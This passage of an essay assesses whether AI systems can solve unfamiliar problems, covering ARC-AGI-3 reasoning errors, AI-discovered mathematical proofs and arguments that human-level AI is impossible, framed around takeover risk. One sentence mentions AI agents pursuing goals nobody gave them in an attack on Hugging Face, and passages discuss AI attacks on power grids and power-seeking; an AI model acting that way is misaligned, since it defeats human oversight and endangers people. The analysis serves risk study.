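The games in version 3 let researchers watch a model form a theory and act on it. In May 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The foundation's staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

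The most common error was to discover what a key did without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus had found by its fourth move that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never worked out that copying the picture in the corner meant turning the container into position and then pouring.

The models also mistook the games for ones they had seen in training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, an unrelated game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* says that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake. Recalling Breakout hurt GPT-5.5's play, because the model wasted its moves testing the rules of the wrong game.

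A third error was to win a level without understanding why. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while working on the theory that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, but the next one required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. This is a clear case of what Roitblat warns about, a correct result from a wrong method. A well-designed test can expose the wrong method, as the second level did by requiring the real rule.

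These findings warrant caution for two reasons. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the scored runs, so the foundation relied on separate runs designed to draw out explanations. The standard harness may also have caused some of the errors. OpenAI found that it deleted a model's reasoning after every move, which makes it hard for the model to combine one discovery with another.

In ARC Prize's tests four months later, GPT-6 Astra planned with the rules it had discovered, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in cd82. When it could write code, GPT-6 Astra also checked its own predictions, and such checks might have shown that the theory about teleporting was wrong.

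Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, presumably because it recognised the type of game. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8.

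Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, and that the conventional puzzle may not have tested novelty at all. Ning later said Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, though they were far smaller. The most likely explanation is that the model had improved both at this kind of game and at unfamiliar games in general.

### A matter of degree

AI systems can do more than repeat stored answers, because they have completed games whose designers had kept them hidden and produced the new mathematical proofs of 2026. But they don't work everything out from scratch, as one showed when it mistook ls20 for Breakout. Most of what they do lies in between. They may apply a familiar method to new numbers, or combine several familiar methods in a way that nobody has tried.

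People also use old knowledge to solve new problems. An engineer who designs a bridge for an unusual site relies on equations she learned at university, and we still give her credit for solving a new problem. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI systems do better when a problem resembles something in their training data, but not the stronger claim that they only recall. The results of 2026 suggest that they now need much less resemblance than before.

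For someone worried about a takeover, the effect of an AI's action matters more than where the idea came from. An attack that shuts down a city's power supply does the same damage whether the AI invented it or copied it from a manual. The difference becomes important when a recalled method stops working, for example because engineers have fixed the weakness that the manual describes. The AI would then be stuck unless it could find another weakness. How soon an AI would need to go beyond recall depends on how much of what it needs people have already written down, and on many subjects they have written down a great deal.

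## Can AI work on problems that nobody has defined for it?

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the goal of each game, but a designer chose that goal beforehand. Outside a game, somebody has to decide what the problem is. Roitblat thinks people do this for AI and that it is the hard part. He argues that once they have turned a vague worry into a definite task, the machine only has to do simple calculations.

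### Well-structured, ill-structured and insight problems

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and one of the founders of AI, distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). Chess is well structured because it has a stated goal, a known set of moves and a test for success. Designing a house, Simon's example of an ill-structured problem, lacks all three. Clients may not know what they want until they see a drawing, nobody can list every possible design, and two sensible people can disagree about whether the finished house is a success.

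Roitblat's example is climate change. People could treat it as a problem of removing carbon from the air, emitting less, or protecting themselves from the effects. Venice could raise its buildings or put barriers at the entrance to its lagoon, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. He says that people who use AI on such a problem usually replace it with a well-structured one, and that solving the replacement may not solve the original. For example, a hospital that wants healthier patients might use a program to shorten their stays, and the program could do so by discharging them too early.

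Simon was more hopeful about machines. He thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, because an architect turns a loose commission into a series of smaller tasks that are each well structured. He saw no reason to think that AI would need unknown techniques to do the same.

An insight problem may have a clear goal, but the obvious way of representing it does not lead to a solution. In the checkerboard puzzle, removing the two red corners leaves 62 squares, which 31 dominoes seem able to cover. To see that they can't, the solver has to think of counting the colours, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the board no longer has equal numbers of both.

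People who haven't thought of counting colours get no hint that their approach is wrong. Suppose they place 30 dominoes. These cover 30 red and 30 black squares, so the two squares left over are both black and can't share an edge. The attempt seems to fail by a single domino, so another attempt looks worthwhile. Roitblat borrows a comparison from Simon and Craig Kaplan, in which someone groping for a diamond on the floor of a dark room might do better to look for the light switch. Current AI models, he writes, can search for the diamond or for the switch, but they can't change from one to the other unless their designers built in both.

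In his earlier essay, Roitblat says that the solver of an insight problem receives no starting state, no goal and no tools. The checkerboard solver, however, has all three and lacks only a good way to look at the problem. A mathematical conjecture can likewise have an exact statement and still need an insight, so unsolved conjectures are a good test of Roitblat's 2025 claim that models could not solve insight problems with no known answer.

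### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, since most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős found that he could do better by shrinking the grid. A grid point has only 4 others at a distance of 1, but it has 12 at a distance of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 points are one unit away and the total rises to about 6*n*. A distance of 65 is better still, with 36 points and a total of about 18*n*. Larger grids allow better choices, but the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, for any fixed δ (delta)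 above zero, however small, the number of pairs would be below n^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, the number of partners per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. The difference is too small to see in a drawing, but with enough points the new arrangement gives each point more partners than any shrunken grid does.

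The proof treats the points as numbers. Each point of an ordinary grid stands for a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. If the grid is shrunk by a factor of 5, it includes the number (3 + 4*i*)/5. This number has length 1, so adding it to any grid point gives another grid point one unit away. More numbers of length 1 therefore mean more pairs of points one unit apart. Erdős in effect kept the same number system and obtained more of these numbers by using more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew that suitable systems existed, but hardly anyone had expected them to matter for points on a plane.

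Erdős posed the problem, and OpenAI included it in a collection of his problems that it was using to test a general-purpose model. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) says the model found the argument in one attempt, after which people used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve the presentation. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, to check the proof, and he was soon convinced it was right. The nine then published a shorter and slightly more general version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a further check, in which a system translated the argument into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The translation assumed two earlier theorems, and researchers compared its wording of them with the originals by hand.

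This looks a lot like an insight. Sawin explains that if you try different number systems of a fixed complexity, they all give the same result as Erdős's grid. You see no sign that changing the system will help until you let the complexity grow without limit. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed. He had thought of letting the complexity increase but found the idea "very scary", because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

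Arul Shankar read the reasoning that the model wrote as it worked. The model spent most of its effort trying to refute the conjecture, although most experts believed it. It ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then slowed down at the crucial one and worked out the details. Roitblat had said that a model couldn't switch from one strategy to another unless its designers had built in both. OpenAI had not designed this model specifically for mathematics, let alone for this problem.

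Alon and colleagues disagree about how much ingenuity the proof needed. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. His rough formula is 2^k + t, where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the experts then need. The first term is the number of guesses an expert without hints would need to try every possibility, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and more than a billion for 30. For the unit distance proof, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. Another, from Sawin, would be to try number systems of increasing complexity while keeping the primes within a fixed limit. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on a related problem, though he says he is "speculating wildly".

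Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who wrote the *Remarks* would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together and asked for one. But nobody had a reason to ask. If she is right, a large part of the achievement was deciding what to look for, the kind of work Roitblat says people do for machines. OpenAI supplied the question, but the model settled on trying to refute the conjecture.

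She also warns that a published success doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. A later result makes luck a less likely explanation. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach. Its developers knew by then that the conjecture was false, which OpenAI had not known when its model started.

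### The cheapest way to connect a network

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains why people had missed the unit distance proof. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know an advanced branch of number theory. Few people met even two of these conditions. That explanation doesn't work for another problem that AI solved six months later, because specialists had spent decades looking for exactly the right thing.

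A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose a company can lay cable between towns A and B for £1 million, between B and C for £2 million and between A and C for £3 million. It should lay only the first two cables, since they already connect A to C through B. With thousands of towns, the company can go through the possible cables from cheapest to most expensive, choosing each one unless it would close a loop. This always finds the cheapest network, but sorting the cables by price takes more work per cable as the list grows. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

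Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best method without random choices missed the target only by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network people could ever build. A method that used random choices had already reached the target. Closing the remaining gap would make almost no practical difference, but nobody could do it. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years trying.

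On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solves a problem that people had posed long before. They credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the argument, then made it simpler and clearer.

Aaronson mentions in passing that Anthropic also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis that month, which would settle the most famous question about how prime numbers are distributed.

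Some of the AI's ideas seem to owe less to existing work than the unit distance proof does. On one day in October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the reaction of Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written but said that it introduces "a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information unlike those specialists had used. Lean had confirmed the proof, although apparently nobody yet understood it.

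Roitblat may have been right about the models of early 2025, but his claim about insight problems is false of those that came a year later. He could still say that these models depend entirely on the people who wrote the mathematics they learned from. Victor Wang, another of the nine, raises a version of this concern when he asks whether the number theorists whose papers the unit distance model probably used ever imagined that an AI would derive headline results from them. This is a fair question about credit, but learning from other people's work doesn't show a lack of ability, since Khanna and Moshkovitz learned their subject that way too.

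### Who asked the question?

People posed all these problems, and each came with a test of success. A proof is either right or wrong, and Lean can often be used to check it. A conjecture can therefore meet most of Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem even if proving it takes great insight. Faisal reports ARC Prize's view that the leading AI systems can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result similarly says that "people choose the problems that matter".

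That leaves Roitblat with the narrower claim that machines can solve hard problems but people must pose them. The difference is real but less clear-cut than it sounds, because most people spend most of their time on problems that somebody else has set. A doctoral student often takes a topic from a supervisor, and an engineer works from a specification. Wood had never heard of the unit distance problem before OpenAI's model solved it. Working on somebody else's question therefore doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence.

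Solving a large problem requires setting smaller ones along the way. The unit distance model turned a question about points into one about number systems, and then into one about whether systems with certain properties exist. It broke the problem down itself, as Simon's architect does with a commission.

But dividing up a question is easier than finding one worth asking. Litt says that mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI work so far has come from going through lists of problems and solving some of them. A system that can try everything on a list doesn't need good judgement about which problems matter, but somebody with that judgement still has to write the list. Litt adds that many people in his own field work on long research programmes rather than single problems, and that AI had made little difference there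 by May 2026.

Gowers doesn't expect this to last. He guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. In the same essay, he bet that AI would soon solve problems that people would struggle to dismiss in hindsight as easier than expected. The spanning tree algorithm and the Unique Games proof arrived within about six months. There is less evidence so far for his guess about asking questions. AI agents have sometimes pursued goals that nobody gave them, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but finding a question whose answer turns out to be important is much harder.

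### Tasks with less structure

Most work is less clearly defined than proving a theorem. In forecasting, the question is definite, such as whether a government will fall before a certain date, and so is the rule for scoring the answer. But the forecaster has no fixed set of moves to choose from. They have to decide what evidence matters, where to find it and how much weight to give it, and they learn months later whether the forecast was any good. Memorising old answers doesn't help, because the events haven't happened yet. The website Metaculus runs forecasting contests that AI systems can enter, but people write the questions, and deciding which future events deserve a forecast is often the more valuable skill.

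Running a business comes closer to an open-ended problem. The aim of making money is clear enough, but the owner has to decide what to sell, to whom and at what price, while customers and competitors react. In December 2026, the technology site that published Faisal's report also reported that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that every business had lost money.

All fifteen attempts failed, which is some evidence that skill at proofs and puzzles doesn't carry over easily to commerce. But 77 hours is just over three days, and many businesses run by people lose money over a period that short. The result would be more informative if it could be compared with the results of people who ran the same businesses for the same time, or if it came after a year of trading. An attempt to gain power would be more like running a business than proving a theorem, because opponents would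 respond and some mistakes would be irreversible. Longer tests of this kind would therefore be better evidence about whether AI could take over than another solved conjecture.

### The invention gap

ARC Prize has stated on its website that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". AI's mathematical results in 2026 make this hard to defend, unless "open-ended" means that the innovator also chooses the question. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, should help settle this. Faisal writes that it is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will examine what the organisers call the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas, however skilfully, and creating new ones.

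It isn't obvious how to build such a test. After Astra succeeded at the games, ARC Prize said it was still exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation. If the designers already know the solution to a task, a model that finds it has only rediscovered an existing idea. If they don't know the solution, they need some other way to recognise a good one, such as measuring a program's speed or running a proof checker. But then they have set the goal again, and the spanning tree algorithm has arguably already passed a test of that kind.

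Hassabis has proposed a test that would avoid part of this difficulty. *'It's Soon'* (*The Free Press Journal*, October 2026) reports that he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The testers would already know the answer, which the system could not have read.

The ingredients of general relativity existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity six years earlier, and he had already realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allowed, by about 43 seconds of arc a century. But nobody had yet tied these together with the idea that mass curves space and time, and that falling objects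 follow the curves.

The Mercury problem also shows how much can depend on framing. Some astronomers took the discrepancy to mean that there was an undiscovered planet near the Sun, and searched for it. The task was well structured, since an astronomer either finds the planet or doesn't, and it was sensible, since the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune. But it was the wrong task for Mercury, because explaining the discrepancy required a new theory of gravity, which even skilled observers could not have produced by searching for a planet.

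Hassabis's test would be hard to run fairly. A single later textbook in the training data could give the answer away. There is also far less text from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. A tester who asks the system to make gravity consistent with special relativity has already chosen the problem, and choosing it was part of Einstein's achievement. A success would be most impressive if the testers didn't mention gravity and the system concluded on its own that Newton's theory needed replacing.

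Deutsch's test is stricter on this point because it requires a model to solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem. None of the 2026 results described here meets that standard, because people had chosen the questions the models answered, in some cases generations earlier. No AI system has yet been shown to recognise an important problem before anyone has stated it, or to keep an open-ended project going for months and notice when it has been working on the wrong thing.

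## Is there a proof that machines cannot match human intelligence?

AI systems may yet learn to find important problems for themselves. Step 3 of the argument, that machines will remain unable to solve unfamiliar problems, is certain only if some limit in principle prevents them from doing so. Several writers believe they can derive such a limit from mathematics. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue from Gödel's theorem about proof, Iris van Rooij and her colleagues from the difficulty of learning from examples, and Landgrebe and Smith from their view that nobody can write adequate equations for a brain.

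### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so exactly that a computer could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. In outline, he reasoned as follows:

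1. Give every symbol a number, and combine these so that each formula has a number of its own. If "0" is 1 and "=" is 2, for example, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Anyone can recover the formula by splitting 90 into its prime factors.
2. Facts about formulas now correspond to facts about numbers. The formula 0 = 0 begins with the symbol "0", and correspondingly 90 is divisible by 2 but not by 4. In the same way, the question of whether the system can prove a formula becomes a very long question about whole numbers.
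3. Use this code to build a sentence, G, which means, once decoded, that the system has no proof of G.
4. Suppose the system did prove G. Then a proof of G would exist, and the system could check it and prove that it exists. But that contradicts G, so the system would have proved both G and its denial.
5. So if the system is consistent, it has no proof of G. Since that is exactly what G means, G is true.

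Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. A computer follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove form a formal system with its own G. The computer can't prove its G, but a person who follows the five steps can see that it is true. Since the same argument applies to any computer, Lucas concluded that no computer can be equivalent to a human mind. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, later developed the argument in two books. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still cites both men to support the idea that mathematical insight goes beyond computation.

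The standard reply is that step 5 shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To do better than the computer, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians are confident of this for simple systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. But Lucas needs people to know it for every computer, including one that could prove everything a person can. The rules of such a machine might fill a library, and nobody could tell by reading them whether they contained a contradiction.

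Suppose that a person is such a machine. They could see that their own G is true only if they knew that they were consistent. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, because if it could, it could also prove its G. So Lucas has to assume that people can establish their own consistency in a way that no machine could, which is close to assuming what he wants to prove.

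People don't seem to have this ability. The logician Gottlob Frege worked for years on a set of axioms for arithmetic. In 1902, when the second volume of his book was already at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Another reply, from the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, while the rest of us can see that it is true. That doesn't make us cleverer than Lucas, because the sentence was constructed so that he in particular couldn't consistently assert it, just as a machine's G is constructed so that that particular machine can't consistently prove it.

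The theorem also applies only to consistent systems. Mathematicians guess, make mistakes and correct them, and so do language models. A model that reasons this way could come to believe a statement like G for the same reasons people do. The AI systems behind the new mathematical proofs of 2026 didn't need to be infallible, because people or proof-checking programs could check the results.

Penrose's version might not apply to every machine even if it were sound. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) points out that Penrose thinks human thought may be a computation of some kind, just not one that an ordinary computer could carry out. Guerzhoy distinguishes this view from the belief that thinking isn't computation at all. If brains use physics that today's computers don't, engineers might one day build a device that uses it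 too.

### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), unlike Lucas, accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they also grant that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but say they have proved that finding it by learning from data is intractable, meaning that nobody could do it in a realistic amount of time.

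Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work needed to solve it grows at a moderate rate, for example with the square or cube of the problem's size. The work for an intractable problem grows much faster. If each extra bit of input doubles the work, an input of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She collects examples of situations and of what people do in them, then trains a program to behave in the same way. To make the result as strong as possible, they give her several advantages:

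- Her data contain no errors, and she can collect as many examples as she has time for.
- She can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program exists, and it fits in her computer's memory.
- She needs only some reasonable chance of finding it.

They also set a very low standard of success. Ingenia's program, A, passes if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

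Here *s* is a situation that takes *n* bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The left-hand side is the probability that the program picks a behaviour in B_s. On the right, |B_s| ÷ |B| is the probability that a random choice does, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*.

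Suppose a person might show any of 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours. A random choice is then human-like 1 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the margin is 1/10,000, so Ingenia succeeds if her program is human-like 1.01 per cent of the time. They say that even this is intractable.

### How the proof works

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. You are promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which is true.

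It can be hard to tell labels that a short program could predict from random ones. If a good cipher produced the labels, a short program containing the key would predict them all, but they would look random to anyone without the key. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method that learned human-like behaviour from examples.
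2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on new strings, and repeat the whole process several times to rule out bad luck.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If none does, then almost certainly no perfect program exists.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So Ingenia has no such method.

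Like Hirahara's result, the proof depends on assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved. One is P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", something that seems human-like but gives inhuman responses in a vast number of situations. They add that if an AI seems very human-like, nobody has tested it critically enough. It is reasonable to call for more critical testing, because later tests have shown that many apparent successes were not real. But if every good result is taken as a sign of inadequate testing, no test could count against their conclusion.

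### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. The proof uses the same letter, 𝒟, for the examples of human behaviour that Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from and for the data in Perfect-vs-Chance, which could come from almost any source, including a cipher. A method might work very well on human behaviour but fail on ciphers, in which case we could conclude nothing from step 2.

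The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists have known something like this for decades. A method that can't learn all of these patterns may still be able to learn the ones needed to match human intelligence.

Human behaviour is much more orderly than some of the data the puzzle allows. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only sources of data that a reasonably fast program could imitate. But as Guerzhoy says, these still include sources that produce gibberish no person would write.

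He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already do. Suppose Ingenia wants to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, instead of imitating people. The proof works exactly as before, yet neural networks have learned to do this. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder task than Ingenia because their data are messy and incomplete. But her task is harder in one respect, because the proof requires her method to work on data that have nothing to do with people. We therefore can't assume that the real task is at least as hard as hers.

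Perhaps someone could repair the proof by showing that human behaviour includes the hard cases, since people can work through a cipher with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that the cipher may become easy to learn if the data include the written working. If the data leave out both the working and a secret key, no learner could succeed, but this is an artificial problem that shows little about human intelligence.

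A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for a learner's starting assumptions, which are central to the "no free lunch" theorems. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their designers built in assumptions that suit pictures.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI impossible. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a later article in a psychology journal, nevertheless repeats the theorem as an established result. It adds that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

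### Children and evolution

Children learn to behave like people in far less than 40,000 years. A child hears and sees a limited number of examples and soon responds sensibly to situations that weren't among them. So at least one kind of physical system can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children are born with brains that already have much of what human intelligence requires. That is surely right, but the difficulty for engineers then becomes finding a good enough starting point, which evolution has already done.

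The theorem itself doesn't apply to evolution, which had no human behaviour to copy. But van Rooij and colleagues draw the wider conclusion that it is intractable to make, or remake, a human-level mind. Guerzhoy argues that if this were true of every physical process that might produce minds like ours, then either P = NP or an astronomically unlikely event happened on Earth. The second is logically possible, because anybody able to ask the question would have to be on a planet where the event had happened. But he would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept that explanation.

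A less drastic way out is to accept that producing a mind isn't one of the hard cases. Evolution succeeded because it could improve on partial successes, as when an eye that sees a little is better than no eye. It can't have tried every possibility. Testing a billion billion designs every second for four billion years would cover every possible string of about 116 bits, but a human genome has roughly three billion letters, each worth two bits.

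Evolution took billions of years and a whole planet to produce human intelligence, so its success doesn't show that engineers can do the same in decades. But training a neural network, like evolution, works by improving on partial successes. Anyone who argues that machines can never reach human-level intelligence has to explain why evolution could produce it but no other process of this kind ever will.

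### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith have argued since 2022 for an even stronger claim, that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe has worked in the AI industry for more than 15 years, so he knows the technology. They keep this conclusion in the second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), and restate the argument in a reply to their critics, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

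They divide the world into logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and complex systems, for which this is impossible. "Complex" here doesn't mean complicated. A mechanical watch has many parts, but an engineer can calculate what it will do. Complex systems, such as organisms, have these features:

- They evolve, so their parts and boundaries change.
- Their parts affect each other in ways that depend on what kind of parts they are.
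- Several physical forces act on them at once.
- A flow of energy keeps them from settling down.
- They behave differently in different surroundings.
- The range of states they could be in doesn't stay fixed.

The main mathematical idea in the argument is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average for one case over a long time equals the average over many cases at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of these is 1.05, so a large group of players gains 5 per cent a round on average. But one win and one loss leave you with 90 per cent of what you had (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). After 100 rounds, players who each started with £100 would have about £13,150 on average, because a few would have won enormous sums, but a player who won half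 the rounds would have about 52 pence.

Machine learning relies on past examples being a good guide to future ones, so a model trained in one set of circumstances is not guaranteed to work in another. Landgrebe and Smith say that people and the world they live in keep producing new circumstances, so a model never has that guarantee. But a human brain, they say, can respond adequately to such a world "without any preparation", and this ability is what they mean by intelligence.

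Their account is therefore a mathematical version of the claim that people can handle unfamiliar problems and machines cannot. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a system will fail. People have no guarantee either, since they too learned what they know in the past.

People aren't really unprepared for new problems either, since they bring old knowledge to them. New situations usually have much in common with old ones, and a learner that picks up what they share can cope with the rest. Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists, so they can't attribute this ability to a non-physical power of the brain. They need to explain what the brain does that no other physical system could.

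The gamble doesn't help Landgrebe and Smith much, because it is non-ergodic and yet a few lines of arithmetic were enough to work out what happens to its players. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple case doesn't carry over to real complex systems. If so, the obstacle must be something other than non-ergodicity itself.

They also predict that new tests will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because chatbots constantly answer messages that nobody has written before. On a more generous reading, they mean situations that work in truly new ways. Their essay, published in October 2026, criticises several popular tests, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI examined 138 of these tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per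 cent. But the essay doesn't discuss ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden games were a much better test of their prediction. They could reply that those games have fixed rules and so aren't complex systems. They also acknowledge that flaws in particular tests can't prove that AGI is impossible.

### Could a computer simulate a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith also answer an objection based on the work of Deutsch, who thinks a universal computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system. The objection is that a brain is such a system, so a computer should be able to do whatever a brain does.

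They reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require knowledge nobody can get. You would need the equations for about 10²⁶ interacting particles, the exact starting state of each one, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we could copy a brain particle by particle. But they don't claim that such a system would be uncomputable if we knew all this, so the obstacle they describe is a limit on what we can find out about brains, not on what computers can do.

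They also reply that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events and couldn't forecast an open world. But people can't forecast an open world either. If a computer could simulate an engineer's brain and respond to new events as she would, it could solve the same unfamiliar problems she can, and it would have human intelligence whether or not it could forecast the world.

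Other critics appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like over a limited range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably reply that these theorems don't show how to find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. So the theorems don't prove that AGI is possible, but a proof that it is impossible would still need a separate argument.

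### Practical or logical impossibility?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, reviewed the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). The claim that we cannot model complex systems, he says, may mean either that no known mathematics can model them or that no mathematics ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need to show the second, but that their evidence supports only the first.

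Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to Turing's result about the halting problem. Turing supposed that some program could solve it and derived a contradiction, which rules out all such programs, including ones that nobody has thought of. They have no proof of this kind. They examine existing methods, find them inadequate and argue that a better one would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities for the view that this won't happen. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

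He also found that a complex-systems textbook they cite takes the opposite view. It rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible by nature and describes them as algorithmic.

The 2026 essay doesn't mention Rapaport or supply the missing proof. Landgrebe and Smith write that they don't think the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as a whole. They may be right, but this is a prediction about future mathematicians. It is also an odd basis for a claim about human superiority, since it depends on a permanent limit to human ingenuity.

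### Matching an ability without copying the brain

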